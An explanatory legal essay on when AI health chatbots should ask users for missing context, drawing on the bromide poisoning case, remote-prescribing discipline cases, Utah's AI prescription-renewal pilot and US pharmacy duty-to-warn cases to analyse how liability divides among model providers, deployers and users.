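# When AI systems should ask for missing context, and how liability divides between model providers and deployers

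## What is missing context, and who could have asked for it?

People who ask an AI system for advice often leave out a fact that determines whether the advice is safe. A doctor or pharmacist can ask for that fact, and in some settings the law requires them to. AI chatbots can also ask, but do not always. If someone is harmed after a chatbot answers without asking, a court may have to decide whether it should have asked and which of the companies behind it should pay. Little AI law covers either question, so lawyers reason mostly from older cases about doctors, pharmacists and manufacturers.

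### The bromide case

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes the bromide poisoning of a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history. He had been reading about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and was surprised to find advice only on cutting down sodium. He had studied nutrition in college, and he decided to experiment on himself by removing chloride from his diet. The paper reports that he consulted ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and read that bromide can take the place of chloride. He bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months.

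He then went to an emergency department and said that his neighbor was poisoning him. At first he said he took no medications or supplements. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold. His doctors, with help from poison control specialists, concluded that he had bromism, or chronic bromide poisoning, which was common in the early twentieth century, when many over-the-counter remedies contained bromide. His blood held 1,700 milligrams of bromide per liter, against a normal maximum of 7.3. He recovered over a three-week stay.

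The doctors never had access to his conversation log, so what ChatGPT told him is unknown. They could only infer from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, its reply included bromide. ChatGPT mentioned that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know, "as we presume a medical professional would do".

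That is thin evidence about chatbots in general, since it comes from one old model and the doctors don't say how often this happened. Later retellings also overstate the case. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* reports that the chatbot suggested the man swap one salt for the other. The case report supports only the claim that he had read of the swap, probably in connection with other uses such as cleaning. ChatGPT lacked the decisive fact if he had not said that he meant to eat the substitute; otherwise, its answer was simply bad.

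### What counts as missing context

Missing context is a fact about the user or their situation that the user did not state and that would change what a good answer is. In the doctors' test, that fact was the purpose of the question. The reply could be entirely correct as chemistry and still lead a reader who wanted something to put on food to poison themselves. The definition is limited to facts that would change the answer because users leave out nearly everything about themselves, almost none of it relevant, and a system that asked for all of it would be useless.

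An AI system can also give a false answer when no context is missing. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) describes a study in which investigators asked ChatGPT whether patients could safely take Paxlovid, a COVID-19 antiviral, with verapamil, a heart and blood pressure drug. ChatGPT reported no interaction, but an ingredient of Paxlovid slows the breakdown of verapamil, which can cause a dangerous drop in blood pressure. The question named both drugs, so ChatGPT needed better knowledge of how they interact rather than more information from the investigators.

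Ambiguous wording is a separate problem from missing context. Someone who writes "my pressure is high" may mean blood pressure or eye pressure, and a system can often handle that by answering both readings. The question about chloride was clearly worded. Context also isn't missing when the user has already supplied it. If a user mentions a penicillin allergy and ten messages later the chatbot recommends amoxicillin, which is a penicillin, the system had the fact and failed to use it.

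Medical records complicate the definition a little. Since July 2026 OpenAI has let users in the United States connect their records to ChatGPT, which lets it find some facts they haven't typed. But OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) warns that connected information may be incomplete or out of date. For example, a medication may stay on the list after the patient has stopped taking it, so a system with access to the record may still have to ask.

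Asking does not guarantee an answer, either. The bromide patient at first told the hospital nothing about what he was taking. Etkin and Joralemon cite a meta-analysis in which patients disclosed their use of herbal and similar remedies only about a third of the time, though often because no clinician had asked.

### How many people ask

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% use them to help decide whether to see a doctor. Leaving out a symptom or medication could do the most harm in those last two uses.

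Other surveys give similar or somewhat lower figures. KFF's *Poll* (2026), from a US health policy research organization, put the share who had turned to chatbots for health information in the past year at 32%. A late-2025 survey by West Health (2026) with the pollster Gallup found that one in four adults, or more than 66 million people, had used AI for information or advice on physical or mental health. The three surveys used different questions, so the gaps between their results are weak evidence of growth. OpenAI's own counts are better evidence. *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, the company's January 2026 announcement, put the number of people who ask ChatGPT about health each week at over 230 million, and by July the company put it at more than 300 million. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages concern healthcare.

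Nobody has counted how many of these questions lack a decisive fact, but the Pew survey suggests that some users would hesitate to supply one. Among people who use chatbots for health, 26% said they would be not too or not at all comfortable sharing personal health information with one, and 29% said they would be extremely or very comfortable. Most of the rest were somewhat comfortable.

### Provider, deployer and user

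An answer from an AI system can involve a provider, a deployer and a user. The provider is the company that trains a general-purpose model and supplies it to others or to the public. The deployer builds an application on that model and offers it to users. The user asks for advice or gives the system a task. A pharmacy chain that builds a refill assistant on another company's model is a deployer, and the customer who types a question into it is the user. There may be several deployers in a row. The person who gets hurt may be someone else entirely, such as a child whose parent asked about a dose.

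*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how knowledge is divided along this chain. The company that trains the model knows its limitations and known failures but does not know how others will use it. Deployers fit the model to the setting where harm occurs, but they are often smaller and less technically capable. Users know best what they want the system for, but may know nothing about weaknesses that others found earlier. Reed and his coauthors conclude that no one in the chain has all the relevant knowledge, and they would allocate responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. They are writing about regulation, but the same considerations come up when an injured person sues.

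A provider can train a model to ask for missing context more or less often. The pharmacy in the example knows that its customers take medicines, and it can require them to list those medicines before the chat begins. It can also instruct the model to keep replies short and avoid follow-up questions, and the provider may never learn of that instruction. The customer knows which medicines they take but may not realize that they matter.

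The EU's AI Act defines a "deployer" as a person or body that uses an AI system professionally. A clinic that buys a symptom checker is therefore a deployer under the Act, while the firm that built the checker is usually a provider.

Often one company is both provider and deployer. OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT and also runs the application, so in the bromide case there was no second company to share the blame. The same is true of a suit that Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, brought in a California state court in July 2026. He accuses OpenAI and its chief executive of negligence and the unauthorized practice of medicine, according to MLex's *ChatGPT's advice led to nearly fatal health crisis, Florida pastor alleges* (2026). Hansen reports in *Florida Pastor Sues ChatGPT for Practicing Medicine Without a License* that Winters put off seeking care for blood clots in his lungs after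 ChatGPT had assessed his symptoms. No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI treats asking as something a provider can improve. It said in July that it was working on its models so that ChatGPT would "ask for missing context".

### The law in outline

Negligence is liability for harm that a person or firm causes by failing to take the reasonable care it owed the injured person. The person who sues, called the claimant, has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

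Duty means that the defendant owed the claimant care. Courts consider, among other things, whether the defendant could foresee the harm, and a company that publishes how many people ask it health questions would struggle to argue that it did not expect them. Breach means that the defendant fell below the standard of care, the level of care the law expects of someone in that role. In a malpractice case, which is a negligence claim against a professional, Etkin and Joralemon describe the test as whether a reasonably prudent physician in the same specialty and circumstances "would have inquired". Courts usually speak of a duty to inquire or to take a history. The term "duty to elicit" covers both and means a legal obligation to ask for missing context before advising or acting. Cases on doctors who prescribe remotely are a natural place to look for such a duty.

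Causation may be the hardest element to prove when the complaint is that nobody asked. The claimant has to show that he would have answered the question truthfully, that his answer would have changed the advice, and that he would have followed the new advice. Had the bromide patient sued, he could easily have proved damage, the actual injury. But he would have had to prove causation without a log, and despite evidence that he was set on a personal experiment.

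Product liability is a separate route. It makes manufacturers and sellers liable for harm from a defective product, in some forms without proof of fault. US courts recognize three kinds of defect:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design, as when a jar of table salt leaves the factory contaminated with bromide. The seller is liable however careful it was.
- A design defect affects every unit. In many states the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk.
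- A warning defect is a failure to give reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk.

A complaint that a chatbot answered without asking fits best as a design claim, since the claimant can point to a version trained or instructed to ask as the reasonable alternative. A complaint that it gave no health warning about bromide would be a warning claim. Under an exception for prescription drugs, the learned intermediary rule, a manufacturer meets its duty to warn by adequately warning the prescribing clinician instead of the patient. All of this assumes that a chatbot is a product. One federal court held in May 2025 that it can be, at least for design claims, but Etkin and Joralemon regard liability for chatbots that advise patients directly as unsettled.

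The injured person may also have been careless. Under comparative fault, a jury divides the blame in percentages and the court reduces the award to match, so a claimant with losses of $100,000 who bears 40% of the fault collects $60,000. California applies this rule however large the claimant's share of the fault. Most other states bar the claim if that share is more than 50%, or in some states 50% or more, and a few still bar anyone who was at fault at all. English courts reduce the award by whatever share they think just.

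A defendant could point to its terms of use. When a reporter asked OpenAI about the bromide case, a spokesperson cited terms telling users not to treat the chatbot's output as a substitute for professional advice, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. That argument has some force against a man who spent three months eating a chemical he bought online, but less against a user who left out a fact without knowing that it mattered, because a general disclaimer does not tell users which facts to supply. A user who conceals something after the system has asked for it is in a much weaker position.

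### Reasoning from older cases

Where no statute or precedent settles a question, courts look for a similar earlier case and consider whether the reason for the old rule still holds. Two New York decisions show this method. In *Thomas v. Winchester* (1852), a supplier had put belladonna, a poison, in a jar labeled as dandelion extract, and the court held it liable to a patient whose husband had bought the medicine from a druggist further down the supply chain. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), a car's defective wheel collapsed. The court reasoned that a carelessly made car, like a mislabeled poison, endangers lives, and that the manufacturer knows people other than the dealer will use it. Buick had bought the wheel from another firm but was still liable, because a reasonable inspection would have found the defect.

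The available analogies for chatbots conflict. A doctor should ask for missing context, but nobody expects a reference book to, and in 1991 a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable to readers who had relied on its mushroom encyclopedia and eaten a poisonous species. Etkin and Joralemon give several reasons for thinking that chatbots have become less like books. A chatbot's answers respond to the particular user's prompt and so look like individual counsel, the chatbot tends to go along with what the user wants, and the user can question it. In one experiment, lay readers could not reliably tell inaccurate AI answers from those of physicians. A chatbot can also ask the user for missing context, which a book cannot do. But this ability does not by itself oblige it to ask, and a chatbot cannot examine a patient and has no license to practice.

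Two questions remain. When must an AI system ask for a fact that the user has not stated? If it does not ask and someone is hurt, does liability fall on the provider, the deployer, or the user who left the fact out?

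## When must a clinician who prescribes at a distance ask questions?

A US doctor who prescribes for someone they have never met must first find out about that person's health. Since about 2000, state medical boards have punished doctors who relied on a web form to do this. Such cases are the closest US law has come to a duty to elicit in remote medicine. But the best-known case decided only whether a state could prosecute, and the others concerned professional discipline. No court in these cases awarded damages because a doctor had failed to ask a question.

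### Three cases about web forms

In June 2005 John McKay, a student in California, ordered fluoxetine, the generic form of the antidepressant Prozac, from a website based outside the United States. He filled in a questionnaire, which the site's operators sent through a company in Florida to Christian Hageseth, a doctor in Colorado. Hageseth approved the prescription without contacting McKay, and a pharmacy in Mississippi mailed him the drug. Several weeks later McKay killed himself. He had been drinking and had fluoxetine in his blood.

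California prosecutors charged Hageseth with practicing medicine in the state without a license. He argued that California could not try him because he had been in Colorado throughout. In *Hageseth v. Superior Court* (2007), Presiding Justice Kline rejected that argument. Hageseth knew that the drug would go to a California address, and California may punish an act committed elsewhere if the defendant intended it to take effect in the state. The court did not consider whether he had asked McKay enough questions, since the offense does not require an injury. Hageseth later pleaded no contest, and the trial court sentenced him to nine months in jail.

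The questionnaire had covered suicide risk. In answers that Kline set out in a footnote, McKay said he was not suicidal. He also reported moderate depression and a major attention deficit, yet he listed no current medical conditions and no relevant medical history. A doctor talking to him might well have asked about that mismatch, though nobody knows whether he would have answered differently. Hageseth is about a failure to follow up on an answer, since the form already included the question.

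Deborah Golob's case came closer to what a doctor must find out. She worked for a company called Secure Medical from a cubicle in a pharmacy in Tempe, Arizona. Customers, most of them seeking drugs for erectile dysfunction, completed an online questionnaire, and an operator occasionally asked them more questions. Golob never met or examined any of them. She wrote more than 9,000 prescriptions between February 24 and July 2, 2004, or about 70 a day including weekends, and turned down very few requests. The Arizona Medical Board censured her, put her on probation for five years and imposed a $10,000 penalty. It also suspended her license for up to a year unless she completed 20 hours of ethics courses.

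The state's court of appeals upheld those sanctions in *Golob v. Arizona Medical Bd. of State* (2008). An Arizona statute made it unprofessional conduct to prescribe without first examining the patient or having a "previously established" relationship with them. Golob argued that the customer's fee and her review of the form created a relationship. Judge Ehrlich answered that Golob had no relationship with any of these people before their forms arrived. Under that reasoning, even a thorough questionnaire would not be enough, so the decision gives no guidance on which questions a doctor has to ask.

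Golob had prescribed the painkiller tramadol to a man with knee and lower leg pain, and she admitted in her testimony that the standard of care required an examination to rule out an infected joint. She asked men with erectile dysfunction whether they had seen a doctor in the past two years, though she recognized that the problem could involve prostate or testicular cancer. She told the board that she had to take people's answers "on face value".

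Ehrlich relied partly on *Jones v. N.D. State Board of Medical Examiners* (2005), an earlier North Dakota decision with an opinion by Justice Sandstrom. Miles Jones was a pathologist who spent about three quarters of his working time on autopsies and 5% on internet prescribing. An undercover agent using a false name had obtained Cipro, an antibiotic, from him through a web form. Jones admitted approving 15,000 prescriptions in 2002. The board calculated that even if he worked 80 hours every week of the year, spending 5% of that time on internet prescribing meant he must have approved 72 an hour, with less than a minute for each. He testified that he used to telephone most of the patients but had come to find that the calls were unnecessary and delayed the service.

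The board revoked his license. The state supreme court accepted the findings of misconduct because a reasonable person could have reached them on the evidence. But it sent the case back because the board had not explained why it rejected the fine, censure and warning that its hearing judge had recommended. The board had also conceded that a doctor might properly prescribe over the internet with adequate safeguards. Ehrlich cites the case for the proposition that reviewing an internet questionnaire does not meet the standard of care. That proposition goes well beyond the decision, in which the court deferred to one board's findings about one doctor.

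Neither board had to prove that a patient came to harm. The North Dakota board said that likely harm was enough. A disciplinary record like Golob's would therefore not establish the damage or causation that a negligence claim requires.

### Why regulators distrust a form

The boards' reasons are more useful for AI than their powers of punishment. The Arizona Medical Board's *Internet Prescribing*, an advisory policy statement, gives the fullest list. A form allows no dialogue, so the doctor cannot draw out a proper history. The doctor also cannot be sure of the age or gender of the person who filled it in. Some patients have already diagnosed themselves online and ask for the wrong treatment, and the doctor has no chance to check their symptoms. A form also provides no follow-up. Someone who takes a cholesterol-lowering drug, for example, needs periodic blood tests to check whether it is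 working and whether it is damaging the liver.

The board's best example is erectile dysfunction, for which Golob and Jones wrote most of their prescriptions. Diabetes, vascular disease and prostate disease can all cause it. A man who does not know he has diabetes may leave it off a form even if he answers every question truthfully. Further questions about thirst or tiredness might raise a suspicion, but the board wanted a physical examination and laboratory tests, which would show whether he had diabetes.

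State boards had agreed on much of this by 2002. The Federation of State Medical Boards' *Model Guidelines for the Appropriate Use of the Internet in Medical Practice* (2002) applied the same standards to online and in-person treatment. Before treating anyone, a doctor had to document a history and physical evaluation adequate to diagnose the patient and identify any reason not to give the treatment. Treatment based solely on an online questionnaire fell below the standard of care. George Porter, who chaired the committee that wrote the guidelines, later testified against Jones that the internet did not allow the necessary interaction between doctor and patient. Jones called experts who disagreed, but one of them conceded that Jones's method fell short of what most, if not all, state boards required.

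The guidelines also defined two kinds of website. A "medical practice site" was interactive, required a doctor-patient relationship, and was open only to physicians, their staff and patients. A "general health information site" was not interactive and gave everyone the same information. A chatbot such as ChatGPT fits neither definition, since it responds to each user's situation without a doctor's involvement.

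### Negligence cases about remote advice

Few reported damages cases involve web questionnaires. The closest civil rulings concern advice that a doctor or nurse gave by telephone, by video or through a colleague, and they suggest that distance alone rarely prevents a duty of care.

Golob cited several such rulings in her defense. In one, an Arizona court had held that a cardiologist could owe a duty of care to a patient whose emergency-room doctor had consulted him informally. Ehrlich found these cases irrelevant to whether Golob could prescribe, because they showed only that a doctor's advice can create a duty without a traditional doctor-patient relationship. That principle is more useful to someone injured by a chatbot's advice, although the defendants in those cases were all doctors.

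The Vermont Supreme Court ruled similarly in *White v. Harris* (2011). A psychiatrist had assessed a teenage girl in a single video session for a research study, and she later killed herself. The court held that even this one session created a duty of care, and left the extent of that duty to expert evidence. In *Shannon v. McNulty* (1998), a pregnant woman with signs of early labor had called her health insurer's nurse line, and her premature baby died. A Pennsylvania appeals court ruled that a jury could hold the insurer liable for how its nurses handled her calls. The main complaint was that the nurses had failed to send her to a hospital based on the facts she gave them.

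In the English case *Burne v A* (2006), a mother telephoned a family doctor about her child, who had a shunt, a tube that drains fluid from the brain. The doctor asked open questions and missed that the shunt was blocked. The trial judge held that this was negligent because common sense called for specific questions about the signs of a blockage. The Court of Appeal ordered a new trial because the medical experts had described open questions as accepted practice, and the judge had overridden them without hearing their response to the common-sense argument. A claimant who argues that a clinician should have asked a question therefore needs evidence of what competent practitioners ask, even if the omission looks obvious to a lay person.

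Such a claim can fail on causation, as it did in another English case, *Barnett v. Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1968). Three night watchmen came to a hospital vomiting after drinking tea. The doctor on duty did not see them and told a nurse by telephone to send them home to their own doctors. One of them died of arsenic poisoning. The judge held that the doctor had been negligent, but the widow lost because her husband would have died even with prompt treatment.

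### From physical examinations to checked answers

While boards were disciplining doctors like Golob and Jones, Congress was considering online sales of addictive drugs. Ryan Haight, an 18-year-old Californian, had died in 2001 after taking painkillers he ordered online, prescribed by a doctor he had never met. Under the Ryan Haight Act of 2008, a practitioner must evaluate a patient in person at least once before prescribing a controlled drug over the internet, with some exceptions for telemedicine. The Act does not list questions the practitioner must ask. It also does not cover non-controlled drugs, such as fluoxetine and Viagra, so states continued to set the rules for those.

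States gradually accepted video in place of an in-person visit. Arizona amended the statute it had used against Golob, and a doctor may now do the required examination by telehealth. When North Dakota debated a telemedicine bill in 2019, one senator described the standard as video comparable to an ordinary evaluation. The law that passed accepts a remote examination equivalent to one in person, but not one that consists only of a "static online questionnaire". The word "static" matters for AI because a chatbot that chooses its next question based on the last answer is not static.

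The federal rule loosened too. In March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the Drug Enforcement Administration began to let practitioners prescribe controlled drugs after a live video consultation, without any in-person visit. The fourth extension of that permission runs through December 31, 2026. A separate rule covers buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction. A practitioner may start a patient on it after a telephone call and prescribe up to six months' supply, but must first check the state's prescription database. The check gives the practitioner some facts the patient may not mention, but the database omits most of the patient's medical history.

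Done Global, a telehealth company that sold subscriptions for attention deficit disorder treatment, grew quickly under the pandemic rules. Prosecutors alleged that it arranged prescriptions for more than 40 million stimulant pills. According to the charges, the company kept first appointments short, told prescribers to issue stimulants even to patients who did not qualify, and discouraged follow-up by refusing to pay for it. In November 2025 a federal jury in California convicted its founder, Ruthia He, and its clinical president, David Brody, of conspiring to distribute controlled drugs and to commit health care fraud.

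The case was about deliberate crime, so it does not establish how much a careful prescriber has to ask. But it shows that the people who design a service can be held responsible, as well as the clinicians who sign the prescriptions. Done's executives decided how long consultations lasted and whether anyone would be paid to check on patients afterward. A deployer that tells its model not to ask follow-up questions makes a similar choice, although a bad instruction is much less serious than a drug conspiracy.

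In Britain the concern has shifted to whether patients' answers are true. Customers had obtained weight-loss injections from online pharmacies by misstating their weight. In February 2025 the General Pharmaceutical Council, the pharmacy regulator, issued guidance that stops pharmacies from supplying certain higher-risk medicines based on a questionnaire alone. The prescriber has to verify the answers independently, for instance by speaking to the patient, looking at their clinical records or contacting their family doctor. For weight-loss drugs, the prescriber must verify the patient's weight, height or body mass index. The guidance binds pharmacies through regulation and does not itself entitle a patient to damages, though a claimant could use it as evidence of what a careful pharmacy does. The next section covers pharmacists' own duties when they dispense another clinician's prescription.

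### What carries over to AI

If the designer of a fixed form did not think of the fact that matters for a particular patient, the doctor never learns it. An AI system that relies on a fixed form has the same weakness. A chatbot that answers a health question without asking anything may have less information than Golob did, since her customers at least had to complete a questionnaire.

A chatbot can also overcome some of the boards' objections. It can hold a dialogue, and it could have asked McKay why someone with moderate depression had listed no medical conditions. Whether current models ask such questions reliably has to be judged from test evidence. Speed is weaker evidence against software than it was against Jones. The board inferred from his 72 approvals an hour that he was not giving patients much thought, but that inference depends on how fast a person can read.

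Other objections are that an ordinary chatbot does not know who is typing, cannot feel a swollen joint and usually cannot check what the user tells it. The British approach partly answers these, because a system can look up a record or refer the user to someone who can examine them. That takes time and money, and it makes more sense for a weight-loss injection than for a question about hay fever.

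The legal basis of the American cases is hard to apply to chatbots. Because Golob and Jones had licenses, a medical board could investigate them and take those licenses away, but a chatbot has no license. California's ban on unlicensed practice, the law at issue in Hageseth, covers anyone who "diagnoses" or "treats" as well as anyone who prescribes, and a prosecutor or claimant might try to extend it to an AI company. But Hageseth concerned a doctor who had approved a prescription for a particular person, so it does not settle whether software that offers health advice is practicing medicine.

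The boards could also require clinicians to ask questions at a clear point, before approving a prescription. A patient cannot lawfully obtain a prescription drug without that approval, so the clinician can withhold it until the history is complete. People can act on most chatbot advice without anyone's approval. The man who poisoned himself with bromide, for example, bought it online, so a rule about prescriptions would not have helped him.

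### Utah lets an AI renew prescriptions

In Utah an AI system does have that checkpoint. In January 2026 the state began a pilot program in which a chatbot from the company Doctronic handles prescription renewals. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the program covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions, including fluoxetine and sildenafil (generic Viagra). The AI may only renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, so each patient, unlike Hageseth's or Golob's customers, has already received the drug from a licensed prescriber. It may not handle controlled drugs or change the treatment.

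The program operates under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which kept its draft title when the parties signed it in October 2025. The agreement lasts twelve months and can be extended once, by up to twelve more. Patients must first prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or an old prescription label. Doctronic then checks a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription. These steps address the Arizona board's complaint that an online prescriber cannot tell who is asking.

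The AI then has to take a history with eight parts:

1. the exact drug, dose, frequency and way of taking it
2. the condition the drug is for
3. whether it is working
4. side effects or other changes in how the patient responds to it
5. all other medicines and supplements, to look for interactions
6. recent changes in health, and whether the patient has had the necessary laboratory tests
7. allergies, including new ones
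8. symptoms related to the drug or the condition

This comes about as close as any US legal document to specifying what an AI system should ask. It covers several of the facts that the Arizona board feared a form would miss, including the blood tests. But most of the items are broad headings, so a good deal depends on which questions the AI asks under each one. For example, "symptoms related to the drug or the condition" should lead it to ask a patient on fluoxetine about suicidal thoughts, though the agreement does not say so explicitly.

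The AI must hand the case to a doctor when the database shows a different dose or schedule, when answers conflict, when the case is complex or outside the guidelines, or when the patient may be having complications from the drug. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and a pharmacist with doubts can send a renewal back to a doctor. Conflicting answers like those on McKay's form should therefore reach a doctor.

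Doctors also review the AI's decisions, though less closely over time. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors check every decision afterward, and from then on they review a monthly sample of 5% to 10%. The agreement defines the first stage as 250 patients, although Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's account, describes it as 250 renewals in each class of drug, which would mean far more checking.

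Utah had to suspend some of the rules that grew out of the questionnaire cases to make the program possible. Its telehealth statute restricts prescribing based solely on an online questionnaire or a patient-supplied history. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy agreed to treat the AI as complying with the statute if it follows the agreed steps. The state will not pursue Doctronic for unlicensed practice over these renewals as long as the company keeps to the contract. It also will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that the AI has handled, provided the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. Arizona disciplined Golob for approving prescriptions for people she had never met, while a named prescriber in Utah may leave even the review of patients' answers to the AI.

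The agreement makes Doctronic "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the system, and an injured person keeps every legal remedy against the company. Doctronic must also cover claims against the state agencies that arise from its work. Doctronic is the deployer, and the agreement does not specify whether a separate provider of the underlying model would have to share the cost.

The agreement would probably help such a claimant. Doctronic promised to take a history as a licensed physician would, so a patient whom the AI never asked about other medicines could point to a step the company had agreed to take. The company must also log every decision point, so the patient would have the kind of record that was missing in the bromide case.

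Early results are encouraging but limited. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Yesil (2026), in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*, puts agreement at 97% after a second review. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has begun an independent review.

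Agreement between the AI and a doctor is also a weak test of whether the AI asked enough. The doctor can notice a missing question, and the review is supposed to check that the history is accurate. But if a patient doesn't mention a supplement, neither the AI nor the doctor reading the conversation will know about it, and both may approve the same unsafe renewal. Following patients after their renewals, or giving the AI test patients with hidden facts, would be a better test.

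In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter objecting to the program and called for its suspension. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, supported their call the following month. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the members were worried about side effects and drug interactions. The head of the board said he and his colleagues had learned of the program from the news. In July, doctors were still reviewing every renewal, but Doctronic expected to move to full automation soon.

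In May the state also considered whether the AI should need access to the patient's health record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighed the advantages of a record against the information that clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. This comparison is fair because many doctors renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, and an AI that asks eight sets of questions may learn more than they do. A record would still help with facts that the patient has forgotten or never understood.

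Some facts require a measurement. Drug Topics (2026), a trade publication for pharmacists, points out that Doctronic's AI cannot take the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. It can ask for a recent reading, but many patients will not have one. The pharmacist can take one when dispensing the drug.

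## Does a duty to act on known facts include a duty to find out unknown ones?

Pharmacists mostly dispense drugs that someone else has chosen, and US courts disagree about what duties pharmacists have to customers beyond filling prescriptions correctly. Several state courts have held that a pharmacist who knows a drug is dangerous for a particular customer must act on that knowledge. Courts have been much less willing to require pharmacists to look for such dangers. Lawyers now apply these cases to AI companies, but the cases give only limited support for a duty to ask for missing context. They suggest that an adviser must check when the information already at hand is plainly incomplete or wrong.

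### Four pharmacy cases

In January 1979, Patricia Riff's doctor prescribed Cafergot suppositories for a migraine, with directions to insert one every four hours but no maximum. The reference books that Pennsylvania pharmacists had to keep listed a limit of two per attack and five per week. Morgan Pharmacy copied the doctor's directions onto the label and later refilled the prescription. During one attack of nearly four days, Riff used 15 to 17 suppositories, and after another attack that August, the drug's toxic effects permanently damaged her foot.

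The Pennsylvania Superior Court upheld a verdict against the pharmacy in *Riff v. Morgan Pharmacy* (1986). It rejected the argument that a pharmacy is just a warehouse for drugs, and noted that the jury had found the pharmacy more negligent than the doctor. The pharmacist could see that the prescription lacked a limit and could find that limit in a book. Expert witnesses testified that a pharmacist in that position must either find out whether the patient knows the limit or call the doctor. The first option requires asking the patient, so *Riff* comes closer to a duty to elicit than the other three cases. But the pharmacist could notice the problem without learning anything about Riff's health.

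Patrick McLaughlin was addicted to the painkiller propoxyphene. Over about two months in 1988, a Hooks drugstore in South Bend, Indiana, refilled his prescriptions 24 times. The 1,072 tablets should have lasted 188 days, but he took them in 62. After his doctor refused to prescribe any more, he came close to killing himself.

In *Hooks SuperX, Inc. v. McLaughlin* (1994), the Indiana Supreme Court held that when a customer refills a prescription for a dangerous drug unreasonably fast, the pharmacist must stop filling it until the doctor gives explicit directions. Hooks already had a computer system that showed its pharmacists the customer McLaughlin's history at that store, so the duty would add little burden. The court accepted that fast refills can have innocent explanations, such as recent surgery or an upcoming trip. The refill history alone does not show why the customer is running out,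 so the pharmacist has to check with the doctor. The court refused to end the case before trial, but it did not find Hooks negligent.

An Indiana appeals court followed that decision in 2011, in a case about OsmoPrep, a drug that empties the bowel before a colonoscopy. The claim relied on the customer's age, the amount prescribed and the prescription history that CVS already had, according to Case Clips (2011), a digest from the state's courts. The Indiana Lawyer's *Appeals court reverses summary judgment for pharmacist, CVS* reports that the court reversed a judgment for the pharmacy.

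In *Happel v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2002), the pharmacy knew about the customer's allergies because it had asked. Heidi Happel had filled about six prescriptions at a Wal-Mart in McHenry, Illinois. Each time, the staff asked about drug allergies and she named aspirin, ibuprofen and acetaminophen. In August 1993 her doctor prescribed Toradol, a painkiller that people with an aspirin allergy should not take. He knew about her allergies but not about that restriction. When her husband collected the drug, a pharmacy worker asked about allergies again and he gave the same answer. The pharmacy supplied the drug without a warning, and she went into anaphylactic shock.

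The Illinois Supreme Court applied the state's general test for whether a defendant owes a duty of care, which has four factors:

1. whether the defendant could reasonably foresee the injury
2. how likely the injury was
3. how heavy a burden it would be to guard against it
4. what would follow from placing that burden on the defendant

The first two factors favored a duty because Wal-Mart knew about both the allergy and the restriction on Toradol. The burden was small, since the pharmacist only had to call the doctor or tell the patient. On the fourth factor, Wal-Mart argued that a duty based on what pharmacies know would discourage them from asking about allergies. The court replied that customers who answer such a question will rely on the pharmacy to use the answer, so a pharmacy that chooses to ask must also warn.

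The court called this duty "narrow" and stressed that Wal-Mart was "not being asked to learn the customer's condition". Happel therefore does not by itself support a duty to ask. The decision depends on knowledge that Wal-Mart had only because its staff had asked about allergies. One of its pharmacists testified that pharmacists are required to know a customer's allergies, and similar evidence might support a duty to ask in another case. But a later Illinois appeals court distinguished Happel as a case of actual knowledge, according to National Law Review's *Learned Intermediary Doctrine Protects Pharmacy from Liability for Failure to Warn*. That court also said that Illinois pharmacies need not work out whether a prescription is excessive, which is hard to reconcile with the Indiana approach.

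In the fourth case, CVS knew nothing unusual about the customer. Robert Cottam took trazodone, an antidepressant, and woke with an erection that would not go away. He should have sought help within six hours but waited about thirty, and emergency surgery left him permanently impotent. CVS could print a long information sheet that mentioned painful erections or a short one that did not. Cottam said he got the short one, but the pharmacist testified that she gave him the long one.

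The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held in *Cottam v. CVS Pharmacy* (2002) that pharmacists generally have no duty to warn of side effects when they know of no special danger to the customer. CVS was still liable because it had provided a list of side effects that a customer could reasonably take as complete, and having taken on the task of warning customers, it had to do so with care. The jury assigned 49% of the fault to Cottam, which reduced the award to $357,000.

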